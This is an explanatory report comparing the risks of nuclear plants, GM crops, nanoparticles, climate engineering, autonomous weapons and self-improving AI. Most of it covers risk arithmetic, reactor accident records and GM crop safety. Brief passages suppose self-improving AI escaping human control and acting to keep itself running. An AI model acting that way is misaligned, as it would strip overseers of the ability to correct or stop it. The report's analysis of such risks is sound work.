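# Comparing the risks of AI with those of nuclear plants, GM crops, nanoparticles and climate engineering

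## What does it mean to say that one technology is riskier than another?

Comparative risk assessment compares the possible harms of different activities so that a government or regulator can decide which to deal with first. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition to such comparisons. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of threats to human civilisation, and the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. But AI could do harm in more than one way. A weapon that picks its own targets poses different problems from a system that designs its own successor, and each has something in common with older technologies that people have argued about for decades.

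### Six technologies

Nuclear power plants split uranium atoms to produce heat, which they use to generate electricity. The first commercial plants opened in the 1950s, and roughly 400 reactors now operate. People fear an accident in which the fuel overheats, melts and releases radioactive material over the surrounding area.

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have changed by laboratory methods, most often so that the plants survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. Farmers have grown them commercially since the 1990s. Opponents fear that food from these crops could contain toxins or allergens, and that modified genes or resistant weeds could spread beyond the field.

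Engineered nanoparticles are manufactured particles, usually 1 to 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Sunscreens, paints and coatings already contain them. The worry is that such small particles may enter lungs, cells or waterways and do damage that larger pieces of the same material would not.

Climate engineering means deliberately altering the climate to offset global warming. The most discussed proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has yet done this on a scale that would change the climate. Critics fear shifts in rainfall and termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if a large cooling programme stopped suddenly.

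Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used limited forms for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. People fear that these weapons could attack the wrong people, escalate fighting faster than commanders can follow, and let a small group kill on a large scale.

A self-improving AI system does the research that makes it or its successors more capable. AI companies already use their own models for much of their programming and some of their research, though people still direct the work. The fear is that the systems' abilities will grow faster than anyone's means of controlling them, until people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests.

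### Hazard, risk and expected loss

Someone who calls nuclear power riskier than GM crops may mean that it goes wrong more often, that it kills more people on average, or that its worst accident is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and a decision made with known probabilities.

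A hazard is something that can cause harm, whatever the chance that it does. A risk consists of the possible harms from a hazard, each taken with its likelihood, which is the chance that it occurs in a stated period. The severity of a harm is its size. The encyclopedia's example of flammable material in a factory shows how hazard and risk differ. Replacing the material with one that does not burn removes the hazard. Removing the sources of ignition and installing extinguishers reduces the risk but leaves the hazard in place, so an unforeseen chain of events can still start a fire.

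Expected loss is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its harm, added up over all outcomes. Mathematicians have calculated such values since the 17th century, but their use as the definition of risk came from nuclear engineering, with an American study of reactor safety in 1975. The measure puts different kinds of harm on one scale, but it can give the same value to very different risks. Suppose one technology kills ten people every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million. The expected loss is ten deaths a year in both cases, although the second technology will very probably never kill anyone. Whether a society should treat the two alike is a question about values.

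Willis and colleagues count not only deaths as harm but also damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They point out that an event that killed comparatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but sources disagree about how large. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage and another of 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Willis and colleagues note that the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 passes the lower threshold, and that cancer kills about 10 million people every year. A claim that some technology "could cause a global catastrophe" is therefore hard to judge unless the speaker gives a threshold.

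An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The American statute behind the 2024 assessment uses "existential risk" to mean only extinction. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, use the wider sense and speak of *premature* extinction. Greaves explains the adjective in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*: humanity must die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the catastrophe would be an early end.

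### Counted and judged probabilities

A frequency estimate is a probability calculated from a record of past events. Fortune (2016) reported that an American has a 1 in 9,395 chance of dying in a car crash in any given year, a figure based on a very large number of crashes. A subjective probability states a person's degree of belief, and people fall back on it where no adequate record exists. President Kennedy had no series of earlier missile crises to count when he said, after the Cuban missile crisis, that the chance of nuclear war had been "somewhere between one out of three and even" (quoted in Beckstead and Ord).

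Calculated accident rates lie in between. Engineers know from long experience how often parts such as valves fail, and they use these figures to calculate how often a whole plant should fail. The result depends on whether the failures are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure. If the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion, but a single fire could destroy them all.

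A risk figure of 1% may rest on thousands of observed events, on a model of a machine, or on one person's judgement, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

### How comparisons go wrong

The most common problem is that risks are stated in different units. Nuclear engineers use core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that damage a reactor's core per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Writers on extinction usually state risk per century. Even in one summary table, Willis and colleagues give large asteroid impacts as about one every 10 million years, supervolcanic eruptions as an annual probability of 6.7 in 100,000, and nuclear war as a range for the whole 21st century, from negligible to above 80%.

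Converting between years and centuries takes one formula. If the chance of an event in any year is p, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one event in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Multiplying a small annual risk by 100 gives roughly the risk per century, and dividing by 100 converts it back. A risk of 1 in 100 million a year is about 1 in a million a century, and a risk of 1% a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year. The supervolcano figure becomes about 0.7% a century, and the large asteroid figure about 1 in 100,000. Multiplying overstates larger risks, since 1% a year comes to 63% a century rather than 100%.

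Converting a risk per reactor-year into a risk per century also means accounting for the number of reactors, because many run at once. Four hundred reactors operating for a century make 40,000 reactor-years. With an illustrative core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the chance that at least one core in the fleet suffers damage during the century is about one in three, even though the frequency looks far smaller than "1% a century".

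The formula assumes that every year carries the same chance, independently of the years before. Often nobody knows that yearly chance. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrated the difficulty with two coins, one that can only land heads and one that is fair. Each toss that lands heads is some evidence that the coin being tossed is the harmless one. Similarly, if a technology is equally likely to be incapable of catastrophe or to carry a 2% risk every year, the risk in the first year is 1%, which the formula would turn into 63% over a century. The correct figure is 43%, and it can never pass 50%, however long the period. The yearly chance may also vary. Much of the danger from self-improving systems may fall in the few years when they first appear, so spreading a century's risk evenly would understate the risk in those years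 and overstate it in the rest.

The same arithmetic can put an upper limit on a risk if the record is long enough. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and Beckstead and Ord calculate that the chance of surviving this long would be below 2% if natural events had carried a 1 in 500 chance of extinction per century. No modern technology has a record nearly that long.

The rest of that Fortune article ignored these points when it told readers that they were more likely to die in a human extinction than in a car crash. It took a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, converted it correctly to 9.5% a century, and compared this with a 1 in 120 *lifetime* chance of a fatal crash. Over a lifetime of 80 years, the extinction figure would be 7.7%. This mismatch is a small problem compared with the source of the 0.1%, which was the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate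 change. The review assumed the figure, which nobody had measured, in order to weigh the welfare of future people against that of people now. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, within days a mathematician challenged the calculations in the report behind the story, and the report's experts had to admit mistakes.

Risks are also hard to compare when one of them is conditional. A running reactor poses its risk now, but stratospheric aerosol injection poses its main risks only if somebody deploys it. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, observe that leaving it unused is a feasible option and perhaps the default. If the chance of deployment were 20%, and deployment carried a 5% chance of disaster, the unconditional risk from deployment would be 1%. Only the 1% figure should be compared with a figure for existing reactors. A government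 deciding whether to deploy needs the 5% figure, together with an estimate of the warming that the programme would prevent. Forecasts about self-improving systems may depend on a similar unstated condition, that someone builds a system of the feared kind.

Finally, people mistakenly compare an ordinary accident in one technology with the worst case in another. Asteroids illustrate the problem. According to Willis and colleagues, an asteroid 30 metres wide, which could devastate a city, strikes about once in 100 years; one of 300 metres, which could devastate a country, about once in 100,000 years; and one of 3,000 metres, which would have global effects, about once in 10 million years. There is therefore no single "risk from asteroids" to compare with other risks. Reactors and AI systems can also have accidents of many sizes, so the sound way to compare them is to fix a severity, such as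 a million deaths, and estimate how likely each technology is to reach it.

### Accident, misuse and side effect

A technology can cause harm through an accident, when it fails or behaves in a way nobody intended; through misuse, when someone deliberately uses it to do wrong; or through a side effect, when it works as its makers planned but still does damage.

| Technology | Accident | Deliberate misuse | Harmful side effect |
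|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Core damage and release of radioactive material (the main concern) | Sabotage or military attack | Long-lived waste |
| GM crops | Unapproved variety in the food supply | Minor | Allergens, resistant weeds, spread of genes (the main concern) |
| Nanoparticles | Spill or leak at a factory | Minor | Damage to health or wildlife from normal use (the main concern) |
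| Climate engineering | Sudden stop, followed by termination shock | Deployment by one state against the interests of others | Changed rainfall, damage to ecosystems |
| Autonomous weapons | Attack on the wrong target, unintended escalation | Massacre, assassination, terrorism | Lower barriers to going to war |
| Self-improving systems | Loss of human control | Use by a state or group to build weapons or seize power | Disruption of work and politics |

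Autonomous weapons fit the scheme awkwardly, because they are meant to cause harm. Their risks are the harm that their users did not intend or had no right to inflict, and any wars that would not otherwise have begun. Accidents, side effects and misuse also call for different remedies. More reliable machinery prevents accidents but does little about side effects, and it makes an attacker more dangerous. A good safety record is also weak evidence about the risk of misuse, since attackers look for situations that the designers did not plan for.

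### Technologies that share a name

Many published rankings use headings too broad to show these differences. The Global Challenges Foundation's list of twelve global risks includes "Nanotechnology", "Synthetic Biology" and "Artificial Intelligence". A reader could easily mistake the first two for judgments about nanoparticles in sunscreen and GM maize.

Reactor accidents and nuclear war both involve fission and radiation, but the fuel in an ordinary power reactor contains too little of the readily fissile form of uranium to explode like a bomb. Willis and colleagues estimate that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, but this estimate does not measure the harm a power station could do. The two risks are still connected, because a country that can enrich uranium for reactors is partway to being able to enrich it for weapons.

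GM crops and engineered pathogens are made with related laboratory methods. Beckstead and Ord recount that in 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, which is normally non-lethal in mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice immune to the original version. Unlike a pathogen, which multiplies as it spreads from host to host, a maize plant with an added gene infects nobody, though its pollen may carry the gene to other plants.

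Nanoparticles do not copy themselves, so the quantity in the environment cannot exceed what people have made. The catastrophe stories about nanotechnology concern molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products atom by atom with nanoscale machines, and especially machines that would build more of themselves. No such machines exist. Like "nanotechnology", the heading "Artificial Intelligence" can cover different technologies, such as a drone that chooses its targets and a system that conducts AI research.

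### Four questions

Willis and colleagues decline to rank their six threats by probability, because the evidence for several is too thin and the processes differ so much that a ranking "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they ask the same set of questions about each threat. Four questions are enough for the six technologies here.

An explanation of how a technology causes harm needs to identify the mechanism and whether it works through accident, misuse or side effect. An estimate of how likely that harm is needs to specify the time period, the severity of the harm, and any condition the figure depends on, such as the technology being deployed.

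Risk depends partly on how large the harm can become. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) separates how a disaster starts to do damage, how it grows to global scale, and how it reaches everyone. A hazard may often start to do damage but have no way to grow to global scale. A damaged reactor can release only the radioactive material it holds, but something that copies itself, or acts to keep itself running, has no such built-in limit.

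The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* points out that before a technology comes into use, people often do not know the probability that something will go wrong, and sometimes do not fully know what could. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling on catastrophe from AI, but for supervolcanoes they had an incomplete geological record. They also warn against reading low confidence as low probability, because an estimate based on little evidence may be too low as well as too high.

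## How often do nuclear plants have severe accidents, and how much harm do they do?

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which uranium atoms split and release neutrons that split others. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting rods that absorb the neutrons, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat is 6 or 7% of the reactor's full output just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. In a large reactor, that is roughly 200 megawatts at first and 15 megawatts the next day.

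Pumps must therefore keep water moving over the fuel long after shutdown, and the pumps need electricity. If a plant loses both its connection to the grid and its backup generators, the water around the fuel boils away, in some designs within hours. The metal tubes that hold the uranium then react with the steam, which produces hydrogen, an explosive gas, and more heat. Finally the fuel melts and may burn through the steel vessel around it. The last barrier is the containment, an airtight structure of steel and concrete.

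At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactive material escaped. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the grid connection and a tsunami flooded the generators. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, a sudden power surge during a test, rather than decay heat, blew the reactor apart. An intense fire followed, and the plant had no provision for containment, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

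### Calculating a core damage frequency

Engineers calculate a core damage frequency by probabilistic safety assessment. They first list initiating events, such as a burst pipe or a lost grid connection, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event, they draw a tree of what could follow, with a branch wherever a safety system either works or fails. They take the chance of failure at each branch from records of how parts and operators have performed.

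Suppose a plant loses its grid connection once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start 1 time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a 1 in 5 chance of not restoring power before the fuel melts. The frequency of this sequence is

1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 4 in a million per reactor-year.

The core damage frequency is the sum over all such sequences. But the multiplication treats the two generators' failures as independent. Suppose 1 grid failure in 200 came with a flood that disabled both generators at once, roughly as happened at Fukushima. The flood alone would add 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year, more than ten times the original figure.

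A core damage frequency is a "level 1" result. Level 2 also estimates the release of radioactive material, and level 3 the resulting deaths and illnesses. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical bodies by the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the survey, a common benchmark for core damage is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. China, South Korea and Hungary apply it to new plants and allow existing plants 1 in 10,000, which is also the American and Japanese objective. The Netherlands sets a limit of 1 in a million for both old and new plants, while the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no figure. Some of these numbers are legal limits, and others are only targets. The criteria for large releases are typically about ten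 times stricter, and a few countries add societal risk limits, which cap how often accidents may kill a given number of people.

These figures are for one reactor, but the world has about 440. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists 443 as operable. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Age Distribution* (2026) lists 417 as in operation in July 2026. Its count is lower mostly because the agency lists about two dozen reactors, nearly all Japanese, separately as suspended. If all 440 exactly met one of the criteria, the world could expect the following.

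| Core damage frequency per reactor-year | Average time between accidents worldwide | Chance of at least one in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 years | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 227 years | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,270 years | 4% |

### The record so far

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) reports three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011. The number is three if the Fukushima meltdowns count as one event and five if each melted core counts separately. A rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would have led to about one event. The paper also reports two to four large releases of radioactive material, whereas the calculations implied 0.1.

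Reactors have since run for several thousand more reactor-years without another meltdown. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* puts the total at more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021, and about 415 reactors running since then bring the total to roughly 21,000. The observed rate of meltdowns is now between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 4,200 reactor-years.

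At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, about two events would be expected in 21,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would be about 35%. The record is therefore compatible with the criterion for older plants. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 750. The fleet as a whole has therefore not been that safe, though the newest reactors could be, since they have contributed few of the reactor-years.

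Visualizing Energy also gives a wider count of ten events that damaged a core, one of them Fukushima. That gives a rate of about 1 in 2,000, well above even the looser criterion. But safety assessments usually reserve "core damage" for damage to a large part of the core, so some of the smaller events may not belong in the comparison.

### A few accidents do most of the damage

Three or five meltdowns are too few for much statistical analysis, so Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, also included smaller accidents. They collected 174 events from 1946 to 2014 at power plants, mines, fuel factories and other nuclear facilities. Each event had killed someone or done at least $50,000 of damage. They estimated the cost of each one, including property, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, and added $6 million for every death.

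Accidents costing more than $20 million became rarer from the 1970s onwards, with a sharp drop after Chernobyl. The rate then settled at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. The median cost of an accident also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, although better reporting of small events may explain part of the fall. But the largest accidents became more damaging, and Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events.

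A distribution in which the few largest events account for much of the total harm is called heavy-tailed. Wheatley and colleagues fitted the accidents after 1980 to a Pareto distribution, a standard curve of this kind, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x is proportional to

x^(−α), with α ≈ 0.55.

The exponent α determines how quickly accidents become rarer as they become larger. A loss ten times as large is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times rarer, and a loss a hundred times as large is only about 13 times rarer. Since the loss grows faster than its probability shrinks, each step up in size adds more to the expected loss than the step before. With any exponent of 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits the size of an accident. Wheatley and colleagues put the average loss at about $1.5 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and at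 about $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. A government can't choose between these figures by averaging past accidents, because the choice depends on how bad an accident could be.

They also argue that the very worst accidents are larger than even this curve predicts, because an accident that passes a certain point runs out of control. They call such events "dragon kings". The evidence for them is thin and rests mainly on four unusually large radiation releases in a sample of 15. Chance would produce a pattern at least this strong about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). One of the four is Three Mile Island, whose release Sornette and colleagues leave out of their own count of large releases. Another is the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym, which happened in a waste tank at a Soviet plutonium factory, not a power station. The pattern is weaker still in the cost data.

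The forecasts also changed between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, Wheatley and colleagues gave a 50% chance of another loss as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, and of one as large as Three Mile Island's within 10. The journal article, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), changed these periods to 60 to 150 years for a loss as large as Fukushima's and 10 to 20 years for one as large as Three Mile Island's. For a Fukushima-sized loss, the preprint's forecast is equivalent to an annual probability of about 1.4%, and the article's to between 0.5% and 1.2%. Neither forecast allows for safety improvements made after Fukushima. The 15 years since Fukushima are too short a period to test the forecasts, because even at a risk of 1.4% a year, there would be an 80% chance of no such accident in that time.

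The cost estimates changed even more. The preprint implied that Chernobyl had cost about $30 billion. The later list, reproduced in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) for the University of Sussex, puts Chernobyl at $259 billion and Fukushima at $166 billion. Fukushima's share of all damage thus dropped from about 60% to about a third. The two accidents together still make up 84% of the total in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016), so the central finding holds, but the exact return periods are much less trustworthy.

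The cost of an accident is also a poor measure of how many people it killed. A 1995 coolant leak at a prototype reactor in Tsuruga, Japan, is third on the list at $15.5 billion, but it killed nobody and released no radiation.

### Why the calculations came out lower than the record

Sornette and colleagues compared an earlier set of 99 accidents with the loss curves from safety assessments and found that accidents costing more than $1 billion had been about 100 times more frequent than the curves implied. Specialists already accepted that the curves, which date largely from the 1970s, might understate extreme events, but a hundredfold difference still needs explaining.

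According to Wheatley and colleagues, assessment specialists reply that critics ignore the limits on what an assessment covers. Many assessments consider only failures that begin inside the plant, or only a plant in normal operation, while the historical record covers all accidents, including those caused by tsunamis. On this view, the method is sound, and the estimated and historical accident rates measure different things.

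The reply is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that nobody should quote a core damage frequency as the risk of a meltdown without asking what the analysts left out. Sornette and colleagues say the standard method covers only unintentional failures, at one reactor at a time, in a plant with a good safety culture. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a later analysis of accident precursors, attributes 95% of the risk to external factors. If this is right, an assessment of internal failures covers only a small part of the risk.

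Results also differ between analyses with the same scope. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of similar type and generation, counting only internal failures at plants running at power. The average core damage frequency was 2.5 in a million in Japan and 24 in a million in the United States. Japanese analysts assume lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases ten times lower. Extra emergency equipment installed since Fukushima would account for a factor of only about two. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that a low figure reflects the analysts' data and modelling choices and is not a direct measure of safety.

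Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that many countries responded to Fukushima by extending their risk assessments to combinations of external hazards and to whole sites with several reactors, and have now largely finished the work. There is still no settled way to add up the risks of hazards that tend to strike together. Duffey (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, uses records of severe power failures instead of component data to estimate that core damage from a long loss of power and cooling is 2 to 200 times likelier than recent licensing assessments imply. He describes this as an order-of-magnitude estimate that applies to no particular design, so it is stronger evidence of wide uncertainty than of danger at any one plant.

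### How many people have died?

By mid-2005, scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from Chernobyl, almost all among highly exposed rescue workers. The World Health Organization (WHO) release *Chernobyl* (2005), which gives this figure, reports on a study in which more than 100 scientists projected that up to 4,000 people could eventually die. The Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die* breaks this total down into the deaths of some 50 emergency workers and nine children with thyroid cancer, plus 3,940 projected deaths among about 600,000 emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. According to UN News' *UN issues landmark health report on Chernobyl*, a WHO report the next year projected up to 9,000 deaths in a wider population. It also gave a figure of about 5,000 diagnosed cases of thyroid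 cancer, which most patients survive, among people who were children or adolescents at the time of the accident.

Nobody can check the projected deaths by counting. About a fifth of people die of cancer, so a group of 600,000 would have some 120,000 cancer deaths without any accident. Another 4,000 would raise that number by about 3%, and doctors can't tell which cancers the radiation caused.

The projections are instead calculated from people's radiation doses. Studies of people who received high doses, such as the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, show that cancer risk rises with dose. Radiation agencies assume that the risk stays proportional to dose even at the smallest doses, with roughly a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert (the unit of radiation dose). If ten million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, less than half of what they get from natural sources in a year,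 this rule predicts 500 deaths. Critics object that cells can repair such slight damage, so the true number might be zero. No study has been large enough to settle the question. Applying the rule to more people, including those far away who received tiny doses, can also produce much higher totals for Chernobyl.

Campaigners thought the official figures were too low. In *Whitewashing Chernobyl's impacts* (2005), Greenpeace objected that the reports behind the study did not support its published conclusions. The IAEA, which presented the study, both promotes and regulates nuclear power, and Wheatley and colleagues see this as a reason to want independent data. But the dispute is mostly about the projected cancers, where the evidence cannot show which estimate is right, and much less about the deaths that doctors could identify.

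Nobody died of radiation sickness at Fukushima, but the evacuation was deadly because many of the people moved at short notice were old or ill. Wheatley and colleagues cite at least 573 immediate deaths from the evacuation, and hundreds more expected in the future from cancers caused by radiation. If those figures are right, the evacuation may have killed about as many people as the radiation eventually will. Evacuation also prevented some exposure, so the figures do not show that everyone should have stayed. A less hurried evacuation of hospitals and care homes would probably have saved lives. Visualizing Energy reports that long-term studies also find more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress among people who lived through the three big accidents.

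Dividing deaths by the electricity produced lets us compare these tolls with those of other energy sources. Reactors have generated very roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours since the 1950s (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). If we count all 9,000 deaths projected for Chernobyl and another 1,000 for Fukushima, accidents have caused about 0.1 deaths per terawatt-hour. Widely used estimates for European coal plants are around 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution. Nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 2.5 million people to match that rate.

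The comparison leaves out uranium mining and routine operation, and modern coal plants with good filters are less harmful than average. Much of the coal figure, like the Chernobyl estimates, is projected by adding up small increases in risk over large populations. Even so, the 250-fold gap is wide enough to allow for large errors in both figures. Wheatley and colleagues say they assessed the risk of running reactors, not the risk of shutting them down and burning more fossil fuel instead.

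### How bad could an accident get?

When losses are heavy-tailed, an average over past accidents may be too low because the worst accident has not happened yet. An upper limit on the harm has to come from physics and geography. A reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material, the wind dilutes whatever escapes, and people can leave the affected area.

In the level 3 studies that Sornette and colleagues review, the worst accident eventually kills about 100,000 people and has a probability of at most 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. The death toll is that high only because the studies apply the same rule about low doses. For 440 reactors, the probability of such an accident is at most 0.04% a century. If the studies underestimate it by a factor of 100, as the old curves did for billion-dollar losses, the probability is about 4%. One such accident would raise the death rate from nuclear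 power to about 1.1 per terawatt-hour, still far below that of coal.

It would take a hundred accidents of this size to reach 10 million deaths, the lower of the two thresholds for a global catastrophe. The alternative threshold, $10 trillion in damage, is easier to reach. In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues pointed out that New York and Zurich were both rather close to a working plant, and that losing such a city could cost tens of trillions of dollars. They gave no probability for this, and the plant near New York has since closed. If their curve continued that far, a $10 trillion loss would be about a tenth as likely as another Fukushima. But Chernobyl, the costliest accident on record, cost about a fortieth of that amount, so the data don't show that the curve continues that far.

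Several reactors could also fail together, as three did at Fukushima. Reactors on one site share a coastline and a grid connection. Their pools of used fuel also need cooling, and can hold more long-lived radioactive material than the cores do. Gordon and colleagues list adding up risk across a site among the challenges regulators are still working on. South Korea, for example, calculates the risk of death for each reactor separately, while Britain calculates it for the whole site. If six reactors each caused the maximum number of deaths modelled, about 600,000 people would die, which is far more than in any industrial accident in history but well short of 10 million.

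The risk from war is harder to calculate. The standard method covers only unintentional failures, and the French limit for new plants excludes malicious acts. An attacker can destroy the grid connection, the generators and the containment in one day, so we can't estimate the risk by multiplying their separate failure rates. Russian forces seized Ukraine's six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in March 2022. Fighting repeatedly cut its grid connection, and the crew had to run the cooling pumps on diesel generators. The operators had shut down the last reactor by that September, which reduced the danger considerably, because decay heat falls with time. If a plant loses all power months after shutdown, the crew has days or weeks to restore cooling, compared with perhaps only hours just after shutdown.

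## Have GM crops caused harm, and could they cause a catastrophe?

Nobody has shown that an approved GM food has killed anyone. Some critics still consider GM crops more dangerous than nuclear power because plants, unlike radioactive material, reproduce.

To make a GM crop, scientists choose a gene for a useful trait. For insect resistance, they usually take one from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium whose proteins destroy cells in the guts of certain insects. They add a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in plants. Then they put the combined DNA into plant cells by firing it in on tiny metal particles or by using *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that naturally inserts DNA into plants. They grow the altered cells into whole plants, select the best, and cross them with varieties that farmers already use.

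Transgenesis is the transfer of a gene between species that cannot interbreed. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, and may alter only a few of its chemical letters (nucleotides) without adding a foreign gene. The best-known editing tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. According to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), one of CRISPR's inventors has compared it to a scalpel, while others have likened transgenesis to a blacksmith's hammer.

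The most thorough review of the evidence is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. In 2015, farmers grew GM crops on about 12% of the world's planted cropland, including 83% of soybean land, 75% of cotton land and 29% of maize land. Nearly all these plants resisted insects, tolerated a weedkiller, or both, so experience with them is weak evidence about other traits that someone might engineer.

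### Toxins and allergies

The protein that a new gene produces might be poisonous or cause allergies, or inserting the gene might disturb the plant's own chemistry. Conventional breeding can also produce unsafe crops. Around 1970, American growers had to give up the conventionally bred Lenape potato because it contained too much of a natural toxin.

Developers compare the nutrients and chemicals in a GM crop with those in a similar unmodified variety, and often feed the crop to rodents. If a new protein in the crop resembles a known allergen, researchers should test it on people with that allergy. In the 1990s, blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts reacted to a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene, and the company abandoned the product. If the protein resembles no known allergen, researchers check whether simulated gut fluid digests it, since known food allergens tend to resist digestion.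 The National Academies warn that this test may work less well for the many people whose gut fluids are not very acidic. Tests before sale can also miss an allergen that people have never encountered.

The controls on distribution failed in 2000, when StarLink maize, which American regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Food companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the maize protein was responsible.

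The Academies' committee of 20 examined feeding experiments and records of livestock health from before and after GM feed was introduced. They also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people ate little of it. Cancer rates followed broadly similar patterns in both regions. Diagnoses of autism and coeliac disease rose similarly in America and Britain, and the committee found no link between GM food and obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or food allergies. They concluded that the GM foods on sale posed no higher risk to health than their conventional counterparts.

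The comparison is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Many feeding experiments used too few animals to detect modest differences, and diets on the two continents differ in many other ways. If GM food raised cancer rates by a fraction of a percent, national statistics would not show it. The committee said that small effects would be hard to detect for any new food, GM or not.

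In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the weedkiller that most GM crops tolerate, as probably carcinogenic to humans. The European Food Safety Authority then judged it unlikely to cause cancer. Whether glyphosate is safe is a separate question from whether GM crops themselves are safe to eat, because farmers also spray it on land where no GM crops grow.

### Resistant insects and weeds

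The clearest harm has been the evolution of resistant insects and weeds. Insects that survive on a Bt crop pass on their resistance, and so do weeds that survive a weedkiller. American regulators tried to slow the spread of resistance in insects by requiring a high dose of Bt protein in the plants and "refuges" of ordinary plants nearby.

The method depends on how insects inherit resistance. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 copies of a gene confers resistance. About 1 insect in 500 carries one resistant copy, but only 1 in a million carries two. If the dose is high enough to kill insects with one resistant copy, only those with two survive. A survivor will probably mate with one of the many susceptible insects from the refuge, and their offspring will have one resistant copy, so the crop kills them. The National Academies found that the strategy seemed to work where farmers followed it. Where doses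 were too low or refuges were missing, resistance appeared sooner, and in India the pink bollworm, a cotton pest, became widely resistant to two Bt proteins.

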